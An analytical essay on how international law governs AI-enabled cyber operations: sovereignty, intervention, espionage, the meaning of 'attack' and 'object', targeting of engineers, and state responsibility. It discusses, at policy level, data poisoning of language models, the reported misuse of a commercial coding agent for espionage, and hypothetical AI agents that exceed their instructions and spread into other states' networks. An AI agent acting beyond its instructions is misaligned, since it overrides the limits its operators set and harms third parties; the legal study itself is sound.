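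But it matters who chose the station. Article 57 of the Protocol requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. If officers picked the station and checked what it supplied, they can meet this duty in the usual way. If they told the agent only to weaken State B's army, and the agent picked the station, they cannot have checked a target they did not know about. State A would have to argue that verification by the agent was enough, and it is far from clear that other states would accept this.

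Biggio and Kastelic give the example of destructive software that moves uncontrollably between military and civilian data. Using such software would be an indiscriminate attack under the broader reading of humanitarian law, which treats data as an object. State A would similarly risk breaking the law if its agent spread through the network and State A could not keep it from damaging other power stations.

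The principle of distinction also protects the civilians who build and maintain the agent, but they lose this protection while they directly participate in hostilities. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) reports that most experts at a workshop agreed that a developer who no longer controls or oversees a tool has stopped participating, even if the tool is still running. The experts disagreed about company engineers who work alongside troops. Some thought these engineers lose protection only while they are changing the system, and others thought they lose it for as long as they are available to update it. Under the second view, State B could lawfully target an engineer who was on call but asleep.

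### How much civilian harm State A may risk

Proportionality limits the harm that State A may do to civilians while attacking a lawful target. Article 51(5)(b) of the Protocol prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". If hospital patients are likely to die because their ventilators stop, State A must count those deaths. On the usual view, it need not count inconvenience, such as an evening without television.

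Neither side of this comparison has a unit of measurement, which is also a problem for commanders who use bombs. The agent may make the problem worse because the rule depends on what planners could reasonably expect when they launched the attack. Planners can estimate a bomb's effects from decades of tests, but an agent that finds its own route through a network might cut the power in several ways, some of them much worse for the city than others.

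Lawyers differ over how serious this is. The Australian Army Research Centre thinks planners generally know the effects of an offensive operation in advance, so they can design their systems to act lawfully. Participants in the workshop were less confident. They thought software that uses generative AI to rewrite its own code could be hard to predict. Stuxnet fits the first view well because its developers wrote it for particular equipment at one plant. A general-purpose agent with a broad goal is probably closer to the second.

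The rule still binds State A even if its planners have no idea what the agent will do. In that case, they cannot carry out the required comparison, and they may also be using a method whose effects they cannot limit, which Article 51(4) treats as indiscriminate.

Precautions are the practical steps that commanders must take to spare civilians. They must choose weapons and tactics that minimise harm, warn civilians if circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. When two targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians less. If State A could achieve the same result by cutting only the line to the base, it should do so.

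AI could make some of these steps easier. An agent that can quickly work out which circuits supply the base gives State A a way to spare the city, and because the law requires every feasible precaution, State A may have to use the agent. But AI could also make the attack harder to cancel. If the whole operation takes seconds, no officer can stop it halfway, so State A has to build in the limits beforehand.

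Workshop participants accepted that a commander may sometimes reasonably rely on an AI system's output without checking it when a fast operation leaves no time to do so. They also worried about commanders who have time to check but trust the system out of habit.

State B, as the defender, must also do what is feasible to keep military objectives away from densely populated areas and protect its civilians from the effects of attacks. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) argue in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine the risks civilians face in war. A government's decision to connect an army base to a city's power station may do the same. Even if State B has been careless, State A must still observe every rule above.

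### Reviewing the agent before anyone uses it

Article 36 of the Protocol requires parties to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit their use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review, and other states do not have to accept the result. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but requires reviews of new weapons as a matter of policy.

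State A must first decide whether the agent is a weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025) quotes the US Defense Department's law of war manual, which says that not all cyber capabilities are weapons, and infers that non-weapon capabilities may not undergo the same review. It also cites a US directive that requires legal review of autonomous weapon systems. But the Australian Army Research Centre points out that US policy on such systems expressly excluded autonomous cyber systems. An agent like State A's could therefore fall outside the US rules on autonomous weapons and be subject only to the general review of cyber weapons.

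AI also makes it harder to decide when a review is finished. Afsah describes Article 36 as a continuous duty from a weapon's conception to its deployment. Unlike an artillery shell, which stays much the same after it passes review, an AI agent may behave differently whenever its supplier updates the underlying model, so an earlier review may no longer describe the system in use. Even a new review depends on the available tests, and participants in the workshop thought these often could not make commanders much more certain of a system's reliability.

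Companies build most of these systems, and they have no general duty to ensure that armed forces obey the laws of war. The Lieber Institute article suggests that governments write compliance into their purchasing rules, alongside the existing standards on security and cost accounting. This improvement takes little effort and needs no new treaty.

### Two meetings of experts

In September 2025, American University's law school and four partners held a three-day symposium on cyber operations and international law. A panel led by the Lieber Institute concluded that AI mostly does not create uncertainty in the law of armed conflict. In the panel's view, AI brought a difference of degree and did not raise new kinds of legal questions, as the arrival of cyber operations had. The panel was uncertain whether states would adopt procedures careful enough to comply with existing law.

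The US Army Cyber Institute and the Netherlands Defence Academy held the online workshop mentioned above on 12 and 13 November 2025 for scholars, some of whom had operational or technical experience. The scholars observed that AI makes cyber operations harder to detect, could greatly increase their scale and success rate, and spreads easily because software needs no robot body. Some considered existing law generally sufficient. They reasoned that the possible effects remained the same, so AI brought "a different degree, but not a different kind" of operation.

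Others were not persuaded, arguing that AI was changing too quickly for anyone to predict its implications and that there could soon be more operations than states could defend against. The second argument is stronger because lawyers mostly apply the tests of scale and effects to one operation at a time. A thousand small intrusions could together do as much harm as one bombing even if none counted as force. Some lawyers would add up the effects of related operations, but it is unclear how closely related the operations must be.

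According to the workshop's published conclusions, there are nevertheless no qualitative differences that would challenge existing law. The conclusions do not include the number of participants who disagreed. Military institutions played a leading role in both discussions, and professional military advisers may be inclined to trust the law they work with. The meetings also took place more than a year ago, a long time for a judgement that depends on what AI can do.

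### The Tallinn Manual and the states that have spoken

Much of the detailed legal reasoning about cyber operations comes from the Tallinn Manual. The first edition, from 2013, covered the most severe operations. The second, written by nineteen experts and published in 2017, added more common peacetime incidents. Legal advisers from more than 35 states attended a consultation meeting on it, according to Lawfare's *Tallinn 2.0*. But the Manual is not a treaty. CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* explains that it represents only its authors' views, not those of NATO or any state. The Manual also addresses autonomous operations only indirectly.

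The centre has since started work on a third edition to cover newer state practice, again with Schmitt as director. That work was still under way in June 2025, when the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (2025) announced a contribution on settling disputes. Until the third edition appears, lawyers have to rely on the second, which predates today's AI agents.

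By October 2026, only 37 states, fewer than one in five UN members, had published national positions on how they interpret international law in cyberspace, according to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026). The African Union and the European Union have also issued positions, which cover many more countries. Biggio and Kastelic found that, of the 36 national positions available at the end of 2025, 32 included an interpretation of humanitarian law and 24 mentioned the notion of attack.

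These numbers weaken the view less than they might seem to, because the ban on force and the main rules of humanitarian law are already customary law. They bind State A even if it has never published a position on cyberspace. The number of positions matters more to claims that states have agreed on a detailed reading of those rules, or that a new custom has formed. Thirty-seven governments are too few to show general acceptance, and silence from the rest proves little. Even the published positions have uncertain legal value, according to a study described in Scottish Legal News' *States urged to clarify legal weight of cyber positions*.

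In *Wired Warfare 3.0*, Schmitt considers humanitarian law generally "up to the task" of governing cyber operations during an armed conflict. Elsewhere, Schmitt writes that there is no longer serious debate about whether international law applies to cross-border cyber operations, but that states have been unable to agree on exactly how to apply many of its rules. A government lawyer may therefore know which rules are relevant to an operation but not whether the operation is lawful.

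The power station was an easy case because the turbines broke. Biggio and Kastelic note that few known cyber operations have caused physical harm, and that economic loss and interrupted services are far more common. If State A's agent had switched the station off without damaging the turbines, states would disagree about whether this was an attack, and therefore about whether the rules on proportionality applied.

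## The view that existing rules leave harmful operations uncovered

Most critics of the existing law accept that it applies to cyber operations, but they object that its clearest rules concern death, injury and broken equipment, while most operations steal or delete information or interrupt a service. States dispute what the rules mean for much of this activity, and there are hardly any rules for some of it.

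*International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026), a history of the legal debate in the UN working group that met from 2021 to 2025, describes two camps. One, which included the EU, Japan and Australia, thought existing law was sufficient and wanted to work out how it applies. The other, which included Russia, China, Iran and Cuba, wanted new binding rules to fill gaps. But Russia and Cuba were also cautious about applying international humanitarian law to cyberspace, so agreeing that a gap exists would not settle how to fill it.

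### Whether sovereignty is a rule

A state that sends soldiers across a border without consent violates the other state's sovereignty even if they do no harm. Governments disagree about whether the same is true of sending code.

In 2018 Jeremy Wright, then Britain's Attorney General, called sovereignty a fundamental principle but was not persuaded that it contained a specific prohibition on cyber operations beyond the ban on intervention. On this view, a foreign agency can lawfully enter a British government network and alter files, as long as it does not coerce Britain or break some other rule. France's defence ministry took nearly the opposite position in 2019, saying that a state breaches French sovereignty at least when it penetrates French systems without authorisation or produces effects on French territory by digital means.

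The difference matters most for how the victim may respond, because a state may take countermeasures only against an unlawful act. If a foreign agency spent a month altering files at France's tax office, France could suspend a treaty obligation it owed to the agency's government. In the same situation Britain, by its own reasoning, might have to limit itself to steps that are lawful anyway, such as expelling diplomats. Britain's position also leaves its agencies freer to operate in other countries' networks, which is presumably part of its appeal.

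Most states that have published a view treat sovereignty as a rule that a cyber operation can break. The African Union's common position of 2024 holds that unauthorised entry into computer systems on another state's territory is unlawful however little harm it does, but other states require some minimum effect. The Tallinn Manual's experts could not agree on whether operations that cause neither damage nor loss of function violate sovereignty.

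AI brings more activity into this disputed area. A human team has to choose its targets because each intrusion takes skilled labour, while an AI agent could work through thousands of networks in dozens of countries and make small changes to each network. France might count thousands of breaches of international law where Britain would count none. An agent looking for a route to its target may also alter settings on systems in a country its operators never planned to enter.

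### What makes an intervention coercive

Britain does accept the ban on intervention, as all states do. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice described unlawful intervention as the use of coercion to interfere in matters that another state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy. The court did not say exactly where coercion begins.

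On the narrow reading, a state coerces another by pressing it to do something it would not otherwise do. Shutting down a ministry's network until the government lifts a sanction clearly qualifies. Shutting it down without a demand may not, because it is hard to say what the government is being pressed to do. On the wider reading, taking control of the matter away from the government is enough. Suella Braverman, then Attorney General, moved Britain towards this reading in 2022, when she gave the disruption of essential medical services and energy supplies as examples. Britain and France would therefore both condemn an operation that shut down a hospital system, though for different reasons. They would still disagree about quiet intrusions and small deletions.

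AI could widen the dispute through influence operations. A state that falsifies vote totals takes control of the election away from the other state, which probably counts as intervention under the wider reading. But if a state uses AI to hold tailored conversations with millions of voters, they remain free to vote as they like, even if the conversations change the result. States have long tolerated much foreign propaganda, and they have not agreed on how much persuasion amounts to coercion.

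Many lawyers also think coercion has to be intentional. If an agent has orders only to copy a ministry's emails but crashes the mail server, the state behind it can say it never meant to coerce anyone.

### Why espionage is largely unregulated

No treaty generally prohibits peacetime spying. States punish foreign spies under their own criminal law while employing spies themselves. The Tallinn Manual concludes that cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, although the way it is carried out may be.

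There are some exceptions, such as diplomatic law's protection of an embassy's archives and correspondence. In 2014 the International Court of Justice also ordered Australia to seal documents its agents had seized from a lawyer acting for Timor-Leste. But states have shown little interest in a general ban, which would bind their own intelligence services too.

That tolerance developed when spying required many people. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to spy on technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to the Lieber Institute, the tool extracted large amounts of private data and sorted it by intelligence value, with little human supervision. Such sorting used to take analysts' time, which limited how much stolen data an intelligence service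 could use.

The tool also created back doors, hidden ways to return. An intruder can use the same back door to steal files or, later, to sabotage the system, and the victim cannot easily tell which the intruder plans. France could treat the intrusion itself as a breach of its sovereignty. On the British view, the intrusion may not break the law until someone does more.

### Systems that stop working without breaking

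In armed conflict, most of the rules that protect civilians from targeting apply only to attacks. Biggio and Kastelic divide national positions on what counts as an attack into restrictive ones, which require physical harm, and expansive ones, which also count loss of function. Israel took a restrictive position in 2020. Under France's expansive position of 2019, an operation is an attack if the targeted systems no longer provide their intended service, even temporarily, and the adversary has to act to restore them.

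The Tallinn Manual's experts held a range of views between these positions. Most counted loss of function as damage only if the repair required replacing physical parts. Some also counted it if the repair required reinstalling the operating system or restoring data. Under these tests, whether an operation causes damage depends on how the victim repairs the system, which an attacker may not know in advance.

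One serious argument for the restrictive reading is that armed forces have long jammed radio signals without anyone calling it an attack, and that a commander who can switch something off should have a reason to prefer that to bombing it. The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) accepts that cyber capabilities can let armed forces achieve their aims without necessarily harming civilians. But calling a shutdown an attack does not prohibit it. The commander would have to choose a military target and weigh the expected civilian harm, and a shutdown that hurt few civilians would usually be lawful. This answers most of the argument, though lawyers still disagree about how to weigh a lost service against a military advantage.

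Even on the restrictive reading, armed forces must take "constant care" to spare civilians in all their operations, and they must respect hospitals. But the duty of constant care is much vaguer than the rule on proportionality. An army could use AI agents to interrupt a city's water, banking and transport in turn, each for a few hours, and argue that no single interruption was an attack.

### Whether data is an object

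Humanitarian law prohibits attacks on civilian objects, but Wen Zhou, a legal adviser at the ICRC, notes that no humanitarian law treaty mentions data. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I described objects as visible and tangible, and Israel still holds that only tangible things count as objects. France extends protection to content data, such as civilians' bank and medical records. Some states and scholars would protect only essential civilian data.

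Each of these ways of dividing data has problems. The Lieber Institute's report of the November 2025 workshop on AI and cyber operations says that a test based on whether data is essential is impractical, because it is hard to tell when data stops being essential. A vaccination register, for instance, may be vital during an epidemic but much less important two years later.

AI makes the question more important because an AI model is itself data, a very large file of numbers. Some experts class a model as process data and the material used to train it as content data. A rule that protected only content data would then cover the scans used to train a hospital's diagnostic model but not the model itself, which could be deleted without physically damaging any of the hospital's machines.

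Data poisoning fits the categories even less well. An attacker plants misleading material in the data that an AI system learns from or relies on, to make it give wrong answers. Workshop participants discussed research showing that even a small amount of malicious data can corrupt a large language model. The poisoned model still runs, so it has not obviously lost its function, and the attacker may have deleted nothing. If the model writes code for other systems, the errors can spread, becoming harder to trace at each step.

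Poisoning a medical model would be an attack under any interpretation of the term if the attacker could expect it to injure patients. For a model that assesses taxes, it would depend on whether altering data counts as damaging an object.

### The power station without physical damage

Suppose that State A and State B are now at war, and that State A's agent enters the network of the company that runs the power station. This time it deletes the company's customer records and the list of hospitals that must keep their power during a shortage. It leaves the turbines alone, and nobody loses power that evening.

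| Reading of the law | Customer records | Hospital-priority list |
|---|---|---|
| Only physical harm makes an attack, and data is not an object | Not an attack; State A owes only constant care | An attack only if State A could expect death or injury in a later shortage |
| Loss of function also makes an attack | An attack if the customer system cannot work until staff restore the records | An attack if the control room can no longer protect hospitals during power cuts |
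| Essential civilian data is an object | Doubtful, because customers still have electricity | An attack on a civilian object, so unlawful |
| All civilian data is an object | An attack on a civilian object, so unlawful | An attack on a civilian object, so unlawful |

On the first reading, State A is probably allowed to delete the customer records even if this brings it almost no military benefit. On the last, it is not allowed to delete them even if the benefit is large, because the records make no effective contribution to State B's military action. Even if the power station is a military objective, not every file the company owns is one. The entry for the army base might be an exception.

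The hospital list is a difficult case on the first reading. The list exists to keep hospitals supplied, so planners who ordered its deletion could have foreseen that patients might die in the next shortage. But if they told the agent only to disrupt the company's administration, they might not have known the list existed. Zhou notes that discussions so far have recognised that rules protecting certain objects also cover the data those objects rely on. This could protect the list even if deleting it was not an attack, but the list belongs to the electricity company, and it is unclear how far a hospital's protection extends to another organisation's files.

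In peacetime, France would treat both deletions as breaches of sovereignty. Britain would have to find coercion, which is hard to see in the loss of billing records. Deleting the hospital list is closer to Braverman's examples, though no hospital has yet lost power. If the agent had only copied the files, that would have been espionage, which is not an attack under any of the four readings.

### When the people behind an AI tool can become targets

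Civilians lose protection from attack when they directly participate in hostilities. Under ICRC guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, causes that harm directly, and is designed to support one side against the other. Experts disagree about both these conditions and how to apply them.

An engineer who builds a general-purpose model for sale to the public probably fails the last two. An engineer who adapts State A's agent to disable a particular air defence network the next morning probably meets all three. Someone who repairs the agent's software every week without knowing its targets falls somewhere between these two cases.

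AI also makes it harder to say when participation ends. Most workshop attendees compared a developer who has given up control of a tool to a civilian who plants a roadside bomb. The civilian stops participating once the bomb is in place, unless others know or reasonably expect that the same person will plant more. This comparison fits software that developers finish and hand over, but it is less useful for the on-call engineers the workshop disagreed about, because AI tools often need constant retraining and updates.

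Most participants thought location was irrelevant, so an engineer could lose protection even while working from a country outside the war. They doubted that a state would strike there, partly because a strike would infringe that country's sovereignty.

Rodenhäuser, D’Cunha and colleagues (2025), in *From hackers to tech companies*, stress that a party in doubt must presume that a civilian keeps full protection. They advise governments to keep civilians away from such work where feasible, and otherwise to bring them into the armed forces or at least warn them of the risks. This would leave fewer people exposed to the dispute over what direct participation means, though it would not settle it.

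### Effects that planners cannot foresee

According to the ICRC, planners must assess all reasonably foreseeable effects on civilians, including indirect ones. Self-altering code makes this harder because the program they assess may have changed by the time it reaches its target.

A standard based on foresight also gives states a perverse incentive to know less about their agents, because a state that knows less can foresee less harm. The duty of precaution and the ban on indiscriminate methods partly counter this, but they apply most strongly to attacks. A state that takes the restrictive view can say it never planned an attack if its planners expected only to delete some billing records.

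Data poisoning requires planners to predict the behaviour of the enemy's system as well as their own, though they usually cannot inspect or test the enemy's system beforehand. Workshop participants gave the example of feeding fake satellite videos to an enemy's AI system, and agreed that the results could be difficult to foresee. The system might overlook a tank column, as intended, or direct fire at a village.

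The enemy may also have poisoned the state's own agent without anyone noticing. As a sensible precaution, a commander could ask the engineer who monitors the agent whether it is behaving normally, but doing so involves the engineer more closely in the fighting.

### The ICRC's July 2026 analysis

The ICRC's working paper for states in the Global Mechanism says that operations in recent armed conflicts have cut power to hundreds of thousands of people, kept others from receiving life-saving information, and disrupted banking, water and food storage. It gives few details of individual cases, so readers cannot check how much of this harm involved physical damage. But it treats operations that disable services or delete data without physical damage as among the most important cyber threats to civilians.

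The paper asks states to discuss in more depth how humanitarian law limits such operations. It does not urge them to adopt a particular definition of attack, although the ICRC has argued since at least 2019 that an operation designed to disable a computer network during armed conflict is an attack. The milder wording may be deliberate, since the Global Mechanism works by consensus.

The ICRC says that some AI tools can now perform complex tasks at every stage of a cyber operation, and that both state operators and civilian hackers are using them. It fears that greater speed, scale and autonomy will lead to more indiscriminate attacks, more incidental harm to civilians and uncontrolled escalation. It asks whether existing law provides sufficient safeguards or needs additional limits. The ICRC's *Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026), a statement that its legal adviser Noa Schreuer delivered in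 New York on 22 July, repeats the question. The ICRC leaves this question open even though it is usually a firm defender of the view that existing humanitarian law applies.

### Whether states can settle these points by interpretation

Those who favour existing law reply that unclear wording does not require a new treaty, because states can agree on what "attack" and "object" mean, as they have with other old terms. States made a start in October 2024 at the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, with what Gisel and Rodenhäuser call "the first humanitarian ICT resolution". It affirms that humanitarian law protects civilians against the risks of cyber operations in armed conflict.

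Six states and the ICRC launched the Global Initiative to Galvanize Political Commitment to International Humanitarian Law in September 2024. The ICRC's *Declaration on Preserving Humanity in War* (2026) was issued on 7 December 2026 on behalf of the 133 states that have joined. According to Xinhua's *High-level conference in Jordan adopts declaration on upholding laws of war* (2026), the declaration says that the central challenge is implementation, not a lack of legal protections, and that military AI must remain under human control. The states also agreed to work towards shared understandings of the law, which implies that they do not yet have them on every point.

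Ghana, Luxembourg, Mexico, Switzerland and the ICRC lead the working group on cyber operations, one of the Initiative's seven. They published a first draft of its outcome document on 1 April 2026, and in July the ICRC still called the document forthcoming. The ICRC's *More than 160 states developed practical steps to uphold humanity in war* (2026) announced the publication of guidance from states on 3 November, and its *A collective step forward* (2026) discussed the outcome document on hospitals on 12 November. The cyber document was due by the end of the year, so it has probably appeared too.

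The ICRC said in July that the document would help states carry out their existing obligations "in a manner consistent with the protective purpose" of humanitarian law. This wording favours the broader readings of "attack" and "data", because the narrower ones leave more civilians unprotected, but it does not settle what either term means. Zhou listed both questions as still under discussion around the time of the first draft. Even a clear answer in the document would only be guidance, and it would carry most weight if governments repeated it in their national positions and military manuals.

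Biggio and Kastelic expect views to converge gradually but probably never completely. They recommend that states publish legal analyses of real incidents. This would help, because governments that condemn a cyber operation seldom say which rule it broke. But more than a decade of UN talks has not produced a shared definition of a cyber attack. Interpreting existing rules can do even less about espionage, because no general rule prohibits it.

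## Who is responsible when an AI agent carries out an operation

A state that has suffered an unlawful cyber operation can claim reparation only if it can identify the state responsible. The main rules are in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), 59 articles written by a UN body of legal experts. Courts and governments treat most of the articles as customary law, though they are not a treaty. Under Article 2, a state is responsible when conduct counts as its own, which lawyers call attribution, and breaches one of its obligations.

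An AI agent cannot commit a wrongful act by itself. In its commentary, the International Law Commission explains that a state can act only through people, so a person or group must have acted or failed to act. Lawyers therefore look for the people who launched the agent, supervised it or failed to stop it, and ask what connected them to a state.

Suppose again that an AI agent damages the turbines of State B's power station in peacetime. If a state did this, it very probably used force unlawfully, so the main question is whether a state did it.

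### How a person's conduct becomes a state's

Article 4 treats any conduct of a state organ, such as an army, ministry or intelligence service, as an act of the state. Article 5 adds bodies outside the government that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. In the commission's example, the state is responsible for the policing done by a railway company with police powers, but not for the company's ticket sales. Article 5 would probably also cover a contractor with legal authority to carry out cyber operations, so State B would not have to prove that anyone in government controlled the particular operation.

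Article 7 makes the state responsible even if these organs and bodies exceed their authority or disobey orders, as long as they act in an official capacity. In the Caire case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, then took him to their barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible, partly because the officers had used means available to them only as officers.

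States are not normally responsible for what private people do. Article 8 makes an exception when those people act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the conduct that broke the law.

The International Court of Justice set a high standard for control in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment. The court held the United States responsible for supporting the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, but not generally for the contras' own abuses, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which those abuses took place.

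The International Court of Justice used the same test in 2007 for the massacre at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men. Serbia had financed those forces and paid some of their officers. But the court required proof of instructions or effective control for each operation in which violations occurred, and found none for the massacre. Bosnia could also have won on this point by showing that the forces acted in "complete dependence" on Serbia, but the judges thought the forces had some real autonomy.

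In its 1999 Tadić judgment, the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had applied a looser test, "overall control". A state has overall control of a group if it pays for and equips the group and also helps plan and supervise its military operations. The tribunal was trying an individual and needed to determine whether the conflict was international. The International Court of Justice has kept the effective control test for state responsibility.

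Finally, Article 11 makes a state responsible for private conduct that it later adopts as its own, but not for conduct that it merely praises. In 1979, Iran adopted militants' seizure of the US embassy in Tehran when its leaders endorsed it and decided to keep holding the hostages. Governments seldom admit to cyber operations, so this article will rarely help State B.

### A military unit's own agent

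If State A's cyber command launched the agent, State A is responsible under Article 4. State B has to prove that the command launched the agent and that the agent damaged the turbines, but it does not have to name the officer in charge or show that anyone approved each step. State A would be responsible even if its officers had ignored an order to leave power stations alone.

Responsibility is less obvious if the officers followed their orders but the agent exceeded its own. Marques cites Article 7 in arguing that states remain responsible for AI-enabled operations, but that article concerns organs and other bodies with governmental powers, and software is neither. The same conclusion follows more simply from the fact that launching the agent was already an act of the state. State A therefore has to answer for the consequences, much as it would for a missile that went off course.

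### A state-backed group using a foreign company's model

Now suppose private hackers with ties to State A's intelligence service rent a commercial model from a company in State C, much as a group did with Claude Code in 2025. State A is responsible if its officers told the hackers to damage the power station or had effective control of that operation. State B would need something like an intercepted order to show this, because proof that the service paid and trained the hackers would not be enough.

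The service might instead have asked the hackers only to copy the electricity company's files, and their agent might have wrecked the turbines by accident. According to the commission, a state that gives lawful instructions to people outside its organs does not generally assume the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. Espionage is not generally unlawful, so State A could argue that its instructions were lawful and that the damage clearly went beyond the mission. This defence would fail if State A had effective control of the operation, because it would then be responsible even if the hackers had ignored particular instructions. A government therefore runs less legal risk if it uses a proxy instead of its own cyber command, and even less if it does not direct how the proxy carries out the operation.

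The company is not responsible under the articles, which deal only with states. State C is not responsible merely because the company is headquartered there, and even a state that owns a company is not normally responsible for what the company does. Under Article 16, State C would share responsibility if it knowingly helped State A commit the wrongful act, but it has not done so if it did not know about the rented account.

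### An agent that harms a third state

Suppose instead that State A's cyber command launches an agent against State B, and the agent goes beyond its instructions, spreads through a shared supplier's network and stops the cranes at a port in State D. State A still launched the agent, but it is harder to determine whether State A has breached an obligation to State D.

Whether intent matters depends on the rule State D invokes, because the articles do not generally require it. If sovereignty is a rule of its own, as France holds, State A may have broken it by accident. But many lawyers think unlawful intervention has to be intentional, and they disagree about whether an unlawful use of force has to be. State A could therefore admit that it launched the agent and still deny that it broke the law.

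State A might also plead force majeure, which excuses a state when an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to comply with an obligation. Article 23 does not allow this plea if the state assumed the risk of the event. A state that lets an agent choose its own route through foreign networks has arguably assumed that risk.

To obtain compensation, State D then has to show that the wrongful act caused its loss. Part of this is the factual question of whether the cranes would have stopped if State A had never launched the agent. Engineers may be able to answer it from network records, without knowing why the model took the route it did. The loss must also not be too remote from the wrongful act. The commission found no single formula for deciding this. Tribunals have asked whether a loss was direct or foreseeable, and whether officials caused it deliberately.

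Foreseeability is hard to judge when nobody can inspect a model's reasoning. Marques argues that courts should ask what was reasonably foreseeable when the state deployed the system, whatever its officials intended. A state that skipped adequate testing or supervision would be responsible for harm from the model's predictable behaviour. It also could not easily blame an enemy who had manipulated the model by data poisoning, because security specialists know that technique well. Only a highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break the chain of causation.

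This standard removes the need to explain the model's reasoning, but its result depends on how specifically one describes the harm. Everyone can foresee that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, but hardly anyone could have foreseen that this one would stop the cranes in a particular foreign port. If the general description is enough, State A is responsible for nearly everything its agent does, but State D will usually lose if it has to show that the specific accident was foreseeable. The first reading seems fairer, since State A chose to take the risk and State D had no say in it, but states have not agreed on it.

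Older cases in which several causes combined may help State D. In the Zafiro claim, the crew of a ship for which the United States was responsible, along with other people, had destroyed or looted British-owned property. Nobody could separate the crew's share of the damage, so the tribunal held the United States liable for all of it, though it refused to add interest. State A would similarly find it hard to reduce the compensation it owes by arguing that the supplier's poor security helped the agent spread.

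### A private person with a downloaded model

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, and the developer cannot withdraw it. If a private person uses such a model to damage State B's turbines, and no state instructed, controlled or later adopted the operation, no state is responsible for the damage itself. The ban on force between states does not bind private people, though the attacker has almost certainly committed a crime under national law.

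State B can ask the attacker's country to prosecute or extradite the attacker. To bring a claim against that country, State B would have to prove that the government failed in a duty of its own, most likely by knowing about the operation and doing nothing. A claim against the state where the developer works would be even harder, because the operation may not have used any person or machine on that state's territory.

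### From technical proof to legal attribution

Investigators may trace an intrusion to a server or an account, but they then have to find out who was using it. Lawyers also have to establish that person's relationship with a state, and excellent evidence for one of these steps may be useless for the next.

Britain could not prove who laid the mines that two of its destroyers struck in Albanian waters in October 1946. It argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance, and it called a witness who said he had seen mines being loaded onto the ships at the port of Šibenik. The International Court of Justice sent experts to Šibenik, but in its 1949 judgment, *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, it found the evidence insufficient for so grave a charge and said that those who had laid the mines "remain unknown".

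AI could make technical proof of who carried out an operation harder or easier to get. Many groups can rent the same model, so their methods may reveal less about them. But a company that hosts a model may have records of the account, the payments and every command, which hackers working by hand would not have left with a third party.

If State A ran the agent on its own machines, it will hold the best evidence. Lewis (2022), in *On 'Responsible AI' in War*, describes a "double black box", in which armed forces add military secrecy to technology that is already hard to understand. The Corfu Channel judges recognised a similar difficulty. Because Albania had exclusive control of its territory, they let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided it left no room for reasonable doubt.

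A court could extend that reasoning to an agent's logs, but State B can't be sure that it would. In the Bosnian case, the judges refused both of Bosnia's requests for unedited copies of certain Serbian documents and required "fully conclusive" evidence of genocide.

### Why a victim that cannot attribute cannot use countermeasures

Suppose that State B suspects State A of being responsible for an operation but cannot prove it. State B wants to respond by suspending a treaty that lets State A's airlines use State B's airports. This would normally breach the treaty. Article 49 allows it as a countermeasure only against the state responsible for a wrongful act, and only to make that state stop the act or provide reparation. If State B does not know who is responsible, it cannot invoke this right against any state.

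An honest mistake would not excuse State B. According to the commission's commentary, a state that takes countermeasures on its own assessment does so at its own risk. If it later emerged that a criminal gang had damaged the turbines, State B would have broken the treaty without justification and would owe State A reparation. If State B guessed correctly, its response could be lawful, because the right to take countermeasures depends on who was in fact responsible. The response would still have to be proportionate, be as reversible as possible and involve no force. State B would also have to call on State A to comply first, though it could take urgent measures to protect its rights while offering to negotiate.

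State B can still expel diplomats. In an emergency, it may also be able to plead necessity under Article 25, which does not depend on finding a wrongdoer. For example, State B could perhaps disable a foreign server from which the agent was still attacking its power stations. This would have to be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it could not seriously harm an essential interest of the state hosting the server. The plea is not available once the agent's operation has ended and the peril has passed.

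### Whether the host state has to act

Britain won its case against Albania without establishing who had laid the mines. The court held that no state may knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate another state's rights. Albania's control of its waters did not prove that it knew about the mines. But Albania had been watching the channel closely, and the court's experts found that lookouts on the coast must have noticed the minelaying. In a test on a moonless night, observers clearly saw and heard a blacked-out boat. On the day of the explosions, the Albanians had almost two hours to warn the British ships after sighting them, but did nothing.

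This duty is a form of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps to stop serious harm to other states from its territory. Coco and Dias (2024), in *‘Handle with Care’*, argue that it applies to AI as to other sources of harm. In their view, it covers acts that a state knows or should know about, including those of private people. State B could therefore have a claim against a host state even without identifying the attacker.

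Governments disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. Finland, France and the Netherlands have said it does. Britain, Israel, New Zealand and the United States have doubted that customary law contains such a rule for cyber operations. They can point out that UN members endorsed a very similar standard in 2015 as a voluntary norm, which would be odd if those members already considered it law. They also have a practical reason for caution, because a state that breached the duty could face countermeasures over an operation its own officials did not carry out.

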